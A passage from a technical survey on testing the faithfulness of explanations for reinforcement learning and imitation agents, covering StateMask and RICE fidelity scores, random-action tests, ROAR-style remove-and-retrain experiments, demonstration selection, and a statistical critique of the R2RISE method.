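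Suppose one method's windows cover a tenth of the episode (l/L = 0.1) and randomising them causes 40% of the largest possible change (d/d_max = 0.4). With natural logarithms, the score is ln(0.4/0.1) = ln 4 = 1.39. Another method's windows cover a fifth of the episode, and randomising them causes 60% of the largest possible change, so the score is ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3 = 1.10. The first method scores higher because randomising its windows caused a larger change per step, even though the total change was smaller.

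The highest possible score is 2.30 for a window covering 10% of the episode and 1.61 for one covering 20%, so scores are comparable only between windows of the same length. The length varies in EDGE and StateMask, which both take the top K% of steps and randomise the longest unbroken run among them, so a method that scatters its top steps gets short windows. A single step out of 100 that causes 5% of the largest change scores ln 5 = 1.61, which is higher than the score of the ten-step window in the example. Guo and colleagues reverse the sign, so lower scores are better in their charts.

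The only way to find the chance level is to randomise windows at random positions. A score of 0 can't stand in for it, because in a game where one bad move loses, almost any window may score well above 0.

### What StateMask and RICE found

Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE and two value-based scores, value-max and LazyMDP. Value-max uses the value of the state, and LazyMDP uses the gap between the best and the average action value. StateMask had the highest fidelity score in all ten games, for K from 10% to 40%. Its lead over EDGE was large in StarCraft II and the card game DouDizhu. They attribute the large lead to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes.

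They also used the rankings to attack the agents by overriding actions in the 10% of each episode that a method marked as most important. The table gives the change in winning rate, in percentage points, for the eight games that have a winner.

| Game | StateMask | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | −88.7 | −18.9 (LazyMDP) |
| Pong | −84.9 | −63.0 (EDGE) |
| StarCraft II | −83.0 | −77.3 (value-max) |
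| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.9 | −28.9 (LazyMDP) |
| Connect 4 | −35.4 | −33.3 (EDGE) |
| DouDizhu | −29.9 | −25.2 (LazyMDP) |
| Kick-And-Defend | −28.4 | −28.3 (LazyMDP) |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | −17.2 | −8.1 (value-max) |

The lead is very large in Breakthrough, a board game, and absent in Kick-And-Defend. In StarCraft II and Connect 4, it is no larger than the variation between the three repeats. When the attack covered 30% of the steps, the steps chosen by each of the four methods led to a 97-point drop in the StarCraft II winning rate. The comparison did not include random selection, so it is unclear how much attacking a random 10% of the steps would have lowered the winning rate.

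RICE filled that gap with eight tasks: four with simulated robots, and one each in cryptocurrency mining, network defence, driving and disguising malware. In all eight, the steps chosen by StateMask and by a simpler mask scored higher than randomly chosen steps, and the two masks scored about the same. This is the best evidence that the masks identify steps that matter to the outcome.

The simpler mask maximises the masked agent's return plus a small bonus for each randomised step. This assumes that a random action is never better on average than the agent's own, which is false wherever the agent reliably makes a mistake. If the robot always turned left at a red sign, a random action would do better, so this mask would randomise the junction and mark it as unimportant, even though the robot loses there. The StateMask study had already tested a mask of this kind on weaker agents in four games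 and found poor fidelity. In Breakthrough, that mask changed the return by 28.6%, compared with 12.9% for StateMask. RICE found no such gap, although its agents also had room for improvement.

### Resuming training from critical states

RICE's second test checks whether an agent learns more by training from the marked states than from others. With probability p, a training episode starts from the highest-scored state of a fresh run, and otherwise it starts as usual. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues ran the same procedure with a randomly chosen state from the run instead of the highest-scored one. The gains below are differences from the original agent's average result.

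| Task | Original result | Gain from random states | Gain from marked states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 3,559 | 90 | 104 |
| Walker2d (robot) | 3,769 | 201 | 214 |
| Reacher (robot) | −5.79 | 2.68 | 3.13 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 2,024 | 108 | 115 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 0.73 | 2.20 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −2.30 | 3.62 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 1.42 | 6.73 |
| Malware evasion (%) | 42.20 | 6.40 | 15.33 |

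For the four robots, random states produced 86% to 94% of the gain, so the explanation contributed little. It contributed much more in the other four tasks, although the malware results vary so much between runs that the 9-point difference there is uncertain.

The mixture of starting points also matters. In a case study on malware, an agent trained only from marked states evaded detection 50.8% of the time when it started from such a state, but 36.2% of the time from the normal start. Continuing the original training gave an evasion rate of 38.8%, and training from mixed starts gave 58.4%.

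This test measures where practice helps, which is not quite the same as what decided the episode. Cheng and colleagues point out that the agent may already choose the best action in a critical state, so starting there teaches it little, just as a decisive frame in a demonstration may be redundant for training. A faithful ranking can therefore fail this test. A clear success is more informative because it shows that the ranking contains information that random selection lacks.

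### Ranking whole trajectories

Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, scored individual states in order to rank complete runs. They multiplied the spread of action values by a measure of closeness to the goal:

I(s, a) = (maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)) × |V(s) / V(s_final)|

A trajectory's score is the average over its steps. The scored runs came from throughout training and included both good and bad ones. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the five top-ranked runs had an average return of 207 and took 319 steps. Ranking by the spread alone selected runs that had an average return of 117 and hit the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, the two rankings differed little, with 68.8 and 70.0 steps.

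To check the ranking, they took one top-ranked run. At each of its states, they forced a different action and let the policy continue from there. All of these alternatives turned out worse than the original run. When they repeated this with the run ranked highest by the spread alone, some alternatives turned out better.

This support is weaker than it looks, because Clifford F and colleagues picked the run with the best outcome from the top-ranked set, so the alternatives were likely to be worse whatever the scores. The check also shows only that the path was good, not that the high-scoring states made it good. The same rollouts could test this by comparing the loss after a deviation at high-scoring states with the loss at low-scoring ones. The method is less useful for fully trained agents, because nearly all their runs are equally good. Clifford F and colleagues suggest looking for the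 few critical states within a single run instead.

### When random actions mislead

Replacing an agent's actions with random ones is a crude way to test whether a moment mattered. The test can miss a decisive moment. If exactly one of a game's 18 actions loses, the state is decisive, but a random action is harmless 17 times out of 18. The test can also flag a moment that involved no real decision. A car crossing a narrow bridge only needs to go straight, but ten random steering commands will send it over the edge. Long windows are especially prone to this second error because several random actions in a row can leave the agent in a state it has never encountered.

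One reply is to take the expected loss from random actions as the thing to measure, and to estimate it accurately. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats the random replacement until the average loss is 95% likely to be within 0.2 of the true value. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) uses this loss as the standard for judging scores that take less computation. It then uses those scores to derive a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can take before it is likely to lose more than a set amount. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. This is useful for deciding when to supervise an agent, but the bridge would still count as critical.

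A better test replaces the action with alternatives that the agent might really have taken. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) did this for a language-model agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulator. At each of 172 steps, Zhang compared the original action with four alternatives generated by the model, ran 16 continuations of each, and then repeated the whole measurement. The effects from the two measurements had a correlation of 0.736 but a rank correlation of 0.330, and 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. The standard fidelity test replays each episode once, so it can support claims about averages over many episodes but not about which step decided a particular episode.

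Chance also inflates d. Suppose the delivery robot makes mistakes only at the junction, one time in ten, and the recorded episode earned 12 points. If the tester hands control back at step 3 without altering anything, the robot still scores −20 one time in ten, so the average change is 3.2 points. Forcing a bump at step 3 raises the average change to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 32 = 4.1, because a successful run now earns 11 points, while a failed one still stops after 20 moves with −20. More than three quarters of the apparent effect therefore comes from the robot's occasional mistakes at the junction. The tester can measure this variation by rerunning the episode from the same point without the random action.

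Zhang used such reruns as a control in 30 failed episodes. Switching to a better action at the step where the model had been least confident raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over a rerun of the original action. The advantage over making the same kind of switch at a random step was 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Changing the action helped, but it is unclear whether choosing the step by confidence was better than choosing it at random. A fidelity test needs both controls, and neither is difficult to add in a simulator.

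### Moments that matter only together

A test that randomises actions in only one window can miss important moments when any one of them is enough for success. Suppose an agent passes two keys and needs only one to open a door. Randomising its actions at either key changes nothing, because it picks up the other, although losing both would end the episode. A mask may well keep the actions at one key and randomise those at the other. The actions it keeps are then sufficient for success, but the single-window test would find that randomising them has no effect. StateMask may also overlook a helpful and a harmful moment whose effects on the return cancel out, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

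Guo and colleagues suggest extending the test to several important sequences. A tester can randomise the top windows separately and then together. If the joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses, the windows matter in combination. The number of pairs grows quickly (ten windows make 45), so it also helps to run the test in reverse. Cheng and colleagues describe this version in their survey. The tester disturbs everything except the important steps, and the agent should perform almost as well as before. A ranking that left out both keys would fail this test. Cancellation is harder to detect and requires checking the sign of each window's effect.

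### A mask scored on what it learned

StateMask learns where random actions leave the return unchanged, and the fidelity test scores methods on how well they find where random actions change it. StateMask was therefore trained on nearly the same quantity that the test measures, while EDGE and the value-based scores learned something else. Part of StateMask's lead may show only that its training worked, much as Kim and Park's ranking had an advantage on their own deletion test.

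StateMask's fidelity test does differ from its training. The mask learned to randomise many scattered steps at once, while the test randomises one unbroken window. The test is suitable if the claim is only that random actions at these moments hurt the agent's performance. Showing that StateMask is more faithful than EDGE in general requires an intervention on which neither method trained, such as replacing the agent's action with its second choice. A survey of 41 people does not settle the question. For a near-optimal agent, 71% preferred StateMask's highlights, but they were asked which explanation best matched their intuition, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. RICE comes closer to an independent test by resuming training from the marked states. This clearly beat resuming from random states in driving and network defence, but only narrowly in Hopper and Walker2d.

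## Retraining after removing or keeping the highest-ranked material

Retraining avoids the main weakness of deletion tests, which is that they give the model unfamiliar inputs. The tester removes the material that the explanation ranks highest from the training data, or keeps only that material, then trains new models on the altered data and compares their performance. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test for image classifiers under the name ROAR (remove and retrain), and most of the evidence about it still comes from images.

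### Removing pixels and training again

The case for retraining rests on one comparison by Hooker and colleagues. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly labels 76.68% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the researchers set a random 90% of the pixels in each image to the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The missing pixels therefore account for about 13 points of the drop, and the other 63 came from testing the original network on images unlike those it was trained on.

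The full procedure is:

1. Train a classifier and use the explanation method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on each altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the equally altered test set.
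4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
5. Do the same with a random ranking and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the trained network.

An explanation does well if accuracy is lower than with the random ranking. The table gives ImageNet accuracy (%) at the harshest setting. The last column comes from the reverse test in the paper's appendix, which keeps the highest-scored 10% of pixels and replaces the rest.

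| Ranking | Top 90% replaced (low is good) | Top 10% kept (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradients | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 |

Removing random pixels reduced accuracy after retraining more than removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. The same was true on two other datasets, of birds and food, when 90% of pixels were removed. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly did better than a random ranking. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes their variance.

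Hooker and colleagues set the keeping test aside because most methods scored about the same on it, but its results nearly reverse those of the removal test. The three methods that failed the removal test beat random selection on the keeping test, while SmoothGrad-Squared only matches random selection and VarGrad scores ten points below it. Someone who ran only one of the tests would therefore have recommended methods that do poorly on the other.

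### Information that removal leaves behind

If accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original network. If it doesn't, Hooker and colleagues say that either the network never used those pixels or the same information remains elsewhere in the image. They suggest testing several removal levels, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

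Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate redundancy with a film review: "The movie is great. I really liked it." Even if an explanation correctly identifies "great" as the word the classifier relied on, a new classifier trained with that word masked can still learn from "liked". Their remedy is to recompute the scores after every round of removal and retraining, so that "liked" then ranks first and is removed next. On a set of medical records about diabetes, plain gradients did better than random masking only with this change. However, from the second round on, the scores explain a retrained model, so the test evaluates the explanation method in general rather than the explanation the tester started with.

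Removing the highest-ranked features can also leave informative features with negative scores in the image, which explains how a method can do worse than chance. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that many attribution methods give negative scores to features that count against the chosen answer. Ranking from highest to lowest puts these features last, so they stay in the image however informative they are.

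Suppose a robot's training frames include 100 left turns and 100 right turns. A handrail is visible in 60 of the left-turn frames and 40 of the right-turn frames, so it is mild evidence for going left. An accurate explanation gives it a positive score in the left-turn frames and a negative one in the right-turn frames. Removing the highest-scored features therefore deletes the handrail from the left-turn frames only. This raises the share of visible handrails that accompany a right turn from 40% to 100%. A new network can learn that pattern, so an accurate explanation can fail the test because of a clue the removal created. Cai and colleagues prove that in cases of this kind the feature is more informative about the label after removal than before.

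In the extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), for example, the negative pixels left over from a handwritten 7 form a 1, and those left over from a 9 form a 4.

A negative score doesn't even have to mean that the feature counts against the answer. If the handrail raises the logit for "right" by 0.5 and the logits for all other actions by 1, the probability of going right falls. In general, a feature lowers the probability of answer y when

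exp(ξ_y) < E[exp(ξ_k)]

where ξ_y is what the feature adds to the logit of y, and the average runs over the other answers k, weighted by their probabilities without the feature.

### Ranking by size, keeping, and retraining less

Cai and colleagues propose three changes to the test, which a tester can also combine:

- **Rank by magnitude.** Ignore the sign of the scores and remove the largest ones first. This deals with the handrail but not with the redundant word "liked".
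- **Keep and retrain.** Replace the lowest-scored features and keep the highest-scored ones. Accuracy should now stay high.
- **Fine-tune only the last layer.** Start from the original network, freeze everything except the layer that produces the answer, and train that layer briefly on a tenth of the altered data. With a tenth of the usual training passes as well, this is 100 times faster than retraining from scratch.

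They compared the designs on three sets of small images, using a different type of convolutional network for each: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (both of which contain animals and vehicles). They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, without squaring) and integrated gradients as explanation methods. The table gives accuracy (%) after full retraining with 90% of each image replaced, averaged over five repeats.

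| Dataset and test | Random | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, remove top | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| MNIST, keep top | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10, remove top | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10, keep top | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| STL-10, remove top | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| STL-10, keep top | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

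No method beat the random baseline on any removal test, which matches ROAR's findings. On the keeping tests, integrated gradients came first on all three datasets, though its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 is within the noise. On MNIST, keeping only the 10% of pixels that integrated gradients scored highest gave 98.99% accuracy, but keeping only the lowest-scored 10% still gave 97.02%.

The extended version adds a check that compares the two tests. Keeping the top features should give higher accuracy than removing them. Integrated gradients meets this condition on all three datasets, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad meet it only on MNIST.

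Fine-tuning only the last layer gave integrated gradients a larger lead over random selection on MNIST, with 96.47% against 32.87%, and 31.57% against 19.12% on CIFAR-10. The random control had reached 63.34% on CIFAR-10 after full retraining, so a network with frozen layers adapts poorly to the gaps in its input, and part of the unfamiliar-input problem returns. But the result is more informative about the network that the explanation described. Removing features by magnitude and then fine-tuning the last layer did not solve the problem on CIFAR-10, where every method did slightly worse than random.

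Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to perform best on theoretical grounds, and they count the fact that it did as support for the keeping test. This support is weak, especially because they filled in removed inputs with the same value that integrated gradients uses as its baseline for measuring importance. Their ImageNet results are more convincing because they contradicted that expectation. They compared six methods on a ResNet-50 and on SwinT, a transformer, fine-tuning only the last layer, and scored each method by the area between its keep curve and its remove-by-magnitude curve. Integrated gradients scored 21.50 on the ResNet-50 and 3.31 on the transformer. With 90% of the pixels replaced, keeping its top pixels gave the transformer 9.92% accuracy, compared with 8.01% for random pixels. A smoothed version, which adds noise along the path, scored about 30 on both networks.

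They offer two possible causes but don't test which is right. The network's output may be flat along most of the path from the blank image to the real one, so the average consists mostly of near-zero gradients. Or interacting features may cancel out. For example, if f = (x₁ − x₂)² and the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both gradients are zero throughout, so both inputs score 0. Yet resetting either input alone to 0 at the end of the path would raise f from 0 to 1. Whatever the cause, a good result for an explanation method on a convolutional policy is not evidence that it works on a transformer policy.

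### When the shape of the gap gives the answer away

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed region. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on only the outlines of the selected pixels in CIFAR-10 images. For one method, this gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images. This leaked information makes a good explanation look bad in a removal test, and it makes any explanation whose outline reveals the class look good in a keeping test.

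When the gaps were filled with a fixed colour, the removal and keeping tests ranked eight methods in unrelated orders (a rank correlation of −0.01). The correlation rose to 0.61 when Rong and colleagues filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels by noisy linear imputation. Retraining then hardly changed the rankings, and they concluded that testers could skip it and save 99% of the computing time. Cai and colleagues object that the filling should match the baseline that the explanation method uses, so the choice of filling is still open.

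Blurring a finished heat map cannot add information about the network, but Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that it improved the removal score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Removing a solid block destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy was 62% after removing a random 90% of pixels, but 5% after removing one random rectangle of the same area. The shape of the area removed in the random control therefore matters here as much as in a deletion test.

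This probably helps explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tend to remove whole objects. Cai and colleagues argue that the two methods succeed because neither produces negative scores. But when Hooker and colleagues removed the signs from the simpler methods' scores by squaring them, those methods became only slightly better than random. The sign problem can explain results below chance, but it can hardly explain a fall to 11%.

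### Needed or enough: 100 demonstrations

For imitation agents, an evaluator can remove or keep whole demonstrations. Suppose the delivery robot learns by behaviour cloning from 100 demonstrations. In 90 the sign is blue and the driver goes left, and in 10 it is red and the driver goes right. The robot can learn the right turn from any 3 red-sign demonstrations, and can learn to drive up the corridor from any 5 of the 100. An explanation of the right turn correctly ranks the 10 red-sign demonstrations at the top.

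| Training set | Red-sign demonstrations in it | Does the new robot learn the right turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 removed | 5 | Yes |
| Random 5 removed | 5 to 10 | Yes |
| Top 8 removed | 2 | No |
| Random 8 removed | Usually 9 or 10 | Almost always |
| Top 5 kept | 5 | Yes |
| Random 5 kept | Usually 0 or 1 | In 0.7% of draws |

Removing the top 5 demonstrations changes nothing, because 5 red-sign demonstrations remain and 3 are enough. The robot can therefore do without the 5 that were removed, but the ranking may still be correct, since a perfect ranking and a random one give the same result at this point. The difference appears only at the eighth removal, so a tester who stopped at 5 would not have seen it.

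A new robot trained on only the top 5 demonstrations learns the turn, while robots trained on 5 random demonstrations almost never do. This shows that the top 5 are enough to teach the turn, but the other 5 red-sign demonstrations would have worked equally well. A ranking with 3 red-sign demonstrations and 2 irrelevant ones in its top 5 would also pass this test.

Removal therefore answers the question "is this material needed?", and keeping answers "is it enough?". Someone who wants to shrink a dataset only has to ask the second. Someone who wants to know whether deleting certain recordings would erase a behaviour has to ask the first. A general claim that a ranking is faithful calls for both tests, as does any dataset in which many demonstrations look alike. The results combine as follows, with each test compared against random selection of the same size:

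| Removing the top items | Keeping only the top items | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hurts more than random | Works better than random | Needed and enough |
| Hurts no more than random | Works better than random | Enough, but other material can replace it |
| Hurts more than random | Works no better than random | Needed, but only together with lower-ranked material |
| Hurts no more than random | Works no better than random | No support for the ranking at this size |

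The outcome measured also has to match the explanation's claim. The robot trained on the top 5 demonstrations has never seen a blue sign and will probably turn right there too. If 90% of its test runs have a blue sign, its average return is then 0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 20 = −16.8. A robot trained on 5 random demonstrations typically turns left every time and averages 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 20 = 8.8. Average return therefore makes the correct ranking look worse than random selection, even though on red-sign runs, which the explanation was about, the first robot scores 12 and the second scores −20.

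### What changes when whole frames or demonstrations go

Dropping a frame or a demonstration requires no filler values, so every remaining observation is real and there is no patch whose shape could reveal the answer. But dropping them also changes which situations the agent learns from and how many examples it gets.

ROAR alters the test images in the same way as the training images, but a retrained agent has to get through complete episodes, including the states that the selection left out. A robot trained only on junction frames never reaches the junction, so we can't tell from its return of −20 whether it learned the turn from those frames. The problem is especially serious for methods such as R2RISE, which scores individual frames of demonstrations.

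In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) worked with robot arms and scored each state-action pair by how much training on it should reduce the error on a few good demonstrations. The highest-scoring pairs came disproportionately from grasping, so selecting them filtered out much of the reaching that has to come first. Averaging the scores over each demonstration and keeping whole demonstrations led to higher success rates in a banana-grasping task. When 40 of 100 recordings were failed attempts, keeping the best 60 gave 86.7% success, compared with 56.7% for the best rival selection method. Whole demonstrations preserve the order of events, but a small selection can still leave out some situations, and Lee and colleagues recommend trying several selection sizes.

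Removing demonstrations also changes the amount of training data. Removing 5 of 100 leaves 95, and keeping only 5 leaves 5, whereas replacing pixels leaves the number of training images the same. A fair comparison needs random selections with the same amount of data.

How much removing demonstrations hurts performance depends heavily on the task. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) ranked demonstrations by their estimated effect on a robot's success and retrained on the selections. In a simple lifting task, about 15% of the dataset was enough for the best performance. In a task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse. A correct ranking could easily fail a removal test on the lifting data, as in the example with 100 demonstrations, while even a useless ranking would produce a drop on the nut task. Agia and colleagues also note that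 picking the top demonstrations one by one doesn't account for how they work together, which is how a selection ends up with five red-sign recordings and no blue ones.

Negative scores have a different effect here than they do with pixels. In *CUPID*, a negative score means that training on the demonstration is likely to lower the robot's return. If the tester removes the highest-ranked demonstrations, the harmful ones make up a larger share of what is left, so the return may fall further than it would from losing the good ones alone. Removing the demonstrations with the largest scores in magnitude doesn't help, because this takes out helpful and harmful ones together, and their effects on the return can cancel out. It is better to test the two ends of the ranking separately. Removing the most helpful demonstrations should lower the return, and removing the most harmful ones should raise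 it.

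## Retraining imitation agents on their most important frames

R2RISE was an early attempt to use retraining to find and test the frames of a demonstration that matter most to an imitation agent. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues first described it in a preprint, *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames* (2023). Their published version, under the same title (2024), added a third game and a third learning algorithm. Zheng's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Imitation Learning* (2024), describes the experiments at greater length. The method is simple and works with any imitation algorithm, but the evidence that it finds the right frames is much weaker than it first appears.

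### From random masks to importance scores

The name combines ROAR with RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues for explaining image classifiers. RISE hides random parts of a picture thousands of times and gives high scores to the pixels that were visible when the classifier was confident. R2RISE treats the whole set of demonstrations as the picture, with one row per demonstration and one column per moment. In place of the classifier's confidence, it uses the return of an agent trained on whatever the mask left visible. The procedure is:

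1. Cut every demonstration into short snippets, and draw a random mask that keeps a set share of them.
2. Train a new agent, from random starting weights, on the kept snippets only.
3. Let the agent play several episodes, and average its return.
4. Add this average to the total of every snippet that the mask kept.
5. Repeat with new masks, then divide each total by the number of times a snippet should have been kept.

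As a formula, the score of snippet λ is

S(λ) = (1 / (E[M] × N)) × Σᵢ R(πᵢ) × mᵢ(λ)

where N is the number of masks and E[M] is the share of snippets that a mask keeps on average. mᵢ(λ) is 1 if mask i keeps the snippet and 0 if it drops it. πᵢ is the policy trained on what mask i keeps, and R(πᵢ) is its average return.

Suppose there are four snippets, A to D, and an agent scores 10 if it learned from A and 4 otherwise. Four masks keep two snippets each: A and B, A and C, B and C, and B and D. The returns are 10, 10, 4 and 4, and the divisor is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

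| Snippet | Times kept | Total | R2RISE score | Average return when kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

A correctly ranks first. But B scores almost as high, although it is as useless as C and D, because the masks happened to keep it three times. Dividing by the actual number of times each item was kept, as in the last column, removes this error. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a RISE score estimates this quantity, the average output when an item is included, so the correction does not change what the method is meant to measure.

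### Three games and three learning algorithms

The agents played Breakout and two games in which a ship shoots down enemies, BeamRider and Space Invaders. For each game, a trained reinforcement learning agent supplied 20 trajectories of 1,000 frames. Zheng and colleagues covered the on-screen score so that the imitators could not rely on it. They cut each trajectory into 100 snippets of 10 frames, giving 2,000 snippets to score per game. They trained 100 agents on 100 masks and averaged each agent's results over 20 evaluation episodes.

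They repeated this with three imitation algorithms: behaviour cloning, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) and BCO (behavioural cloning from observation). GAIL trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that this network classifies as the demonstrator's. BCO is not given the demonstrator's actions, so it infers them from pairs of neighbouring frames.

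The three accounts differ on the number of masks. In the preprint, Zheng and colleagues describe 100 masks for each combination of five random seeds and five masking levels (from 10% to 90%), which would mean 2,500 agents if all of them were used for one map. The published version mentions only 100 retrained models, and in the thesis Zheng gives 1,000 masks as an example. The calculations below use the published figure of 100 unless otherwise stated.

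### How much random selections differ

Before scoring any snippets, Zheng and colleagues checked whether it matters which frames an agent learns from. They cut each trajectory into ten segments, made ten random selections of the same number of segments, and trained one agent on each selection. The table gives the lowest and highest average returns of these agents and the return of an agent trained on all the frames.

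| Game (demonstrator's return) | Algorithm | Lowest of ten | Highest of ten | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider (735.0) | Behaviour cloning | 573.2 | 732.1 | 1,884.2 |
| | GAIL | 290.4 | 440.8 | 387.5 |
| | BCO | 88.0 | 710.4 | 598.0 |
| Breakout (34.7) | Behaviour cloning | 4.2 | 25.8 | 15.6 |
| | GAIL | 3.3 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| | BCO | 2.9 | 13.4 | 16.8 |
| Space Invaders (679.5) | Behaviour cloning | 330.8 | 529.5 | 486.7 |
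| | GAIL | 275.6 | 441.3 | 361.6 |
| | BCO | 59.5 | 460.4 | 203.0 |

They concluded that frames do not contribute equally. That is very likely true, but these numbers do not establish it. Only one agent was trained on each selection, so the spread mixes the effect of the frames with luck in training and evaluation.

For behaviour cloning in BeamRider, chance variation between evaluation episodes could account for most of the spread in the agents' average returns. Single-episode returns have a standard deviation of about 195, so an average over 20 episodes has a standard error of 195/√20, or about 44. The highest and lowest averages among ten equally good agents would then typically differ by about 3.1 × 44 = 136 points, and the observed difference is 159. In Breakout, the same calculation gives about 5 points against an observed 21.6, so something else must have contributed. Training several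 agents on the same selection of frames would show whether the difference came from the frames or from variation in training. The analysis of variance that Zheng and colleagues report does not separate these causes, because it compares the three algorithms with each other.

In six of the nine rows, the best agent trained on part of the data beat the agent trained on all of it. Some frames may have been harmful, but the best of ten noisy results will often look good by chance.

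Behaviour cloning on all the BeamRider frames scored 1,884.2, the strangest result in the table. The agent was trained to copy its demonstrator but scored 2.6 times as much, while none of the ten agents trained on parts of the same data scored above 732.1. Chance variation in the evaluation is not a plausible cause, since the uncertainty of the 1,884.2 average is only about 150. Zheng notes in the thesis that the score nearly tripled without masking, but neither the thesis nor the paper explains why the agent outscored its demonstrator.

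This can happen for ordinary reasons. The recordings stop after 1,000 frames, so 735 may be the score for only part of a game, and an agent that plays to the end can score higher. A clone that always takes the most likely action may also play better than a demonstrator that sometimes picks a worse one at random. However, both explanations should apply to the partly trained agents too. The evaluation settings may have differed for the unmasked agent, but GAIL and BCO show no such jump when trained on all the frames. The score could also have come from a single unusual training run. Until someone repeats the training, comparisons between masked and unmasked cloning agents in BeamRider mean little, but comparisons among the masked agents do not depend on the unmasked score.

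### Chance in the number of times a snippet is kept

The problem with snippet B in the example is serious at R2RISE's actual scale. Suppose the frames made no difference, so every agent scored 600, and each of 100 masks kept half the snippets. On average, 50 masks keep a given snippet, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A snippet that 55 masks keep scores 55 × 600/50 = 660, and one that 45 masks keep scores 540. Chance alone therefore moves a typical score by 10%. For N masks that each keep a share p of the snippets, the typical relative error is √((1 − p)/(pN)).

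| Share of snippets kept | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error with 100 masks | 3% | 7% | 10% | 15% | 30% |

This error can easily be larger than the effect the method is meant to measure. With masks that keep half the snippets, behaviour cloning in BeamRider averaged around 640 points, so the error would be about 64 points. If the agents' returns varied as they did in the experiment with ten segments, their standard deviation was about 52 points, which would move a snippet's score by only about 52/√50 = 7 points. The resulting map would mostly show how often each snippet happened to be kept. In Breakout, the two contributions would be about equal, at 1.3 and 1.0 points.

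In the thesis's comparison of random selections, Zheng trains every agent on the same number of frames. But the number of masks that keep a particular snippet can still vary, and neither the published algorithm nor the thesis describes a step to balance these counts. Anyone who reuses the code should check the masks it generates before interpreting the map.

The formula comes from RISE, where the shortcut is fairly harmless because Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 to 8,000 masks, which brings the error down to between 1% and 2%. They could use so many because each mask requires one run of a trained classifier, whereas each mask in R2RISE requires a full training run.

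Correcting the formula costs nothing. Besides dividing by the actual count, a tester can use the version from Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, a toolkit for explaining weather forecasting models:

S(λ) = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)(mᵢ(λ) − m̄(λ)) / Σᵢ (mᵢ(λ) − m̄(λ))²

Here Rᵢ is the output for mask i, and the bars mark averages over all masks. For masks that either keep or drop a snippet entirely, this equals the average return when the snippet was kept minus the average when it was dropped. If every agent scored 600, every snippet would now score 0.

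### 100 returns for 2,000 scores

Correcting the formula does not remove the errors caused by too little data. In the example with four snippets, the corrected formula gives A a score of 6, B −4, C 0 and D −4, even though B, C and D have no effect. The remaining differences come from which snippets the masks happened to keep together. R2RISE has this problem on a much larger scale, because it estimates 2,000 scores from 100 returns.

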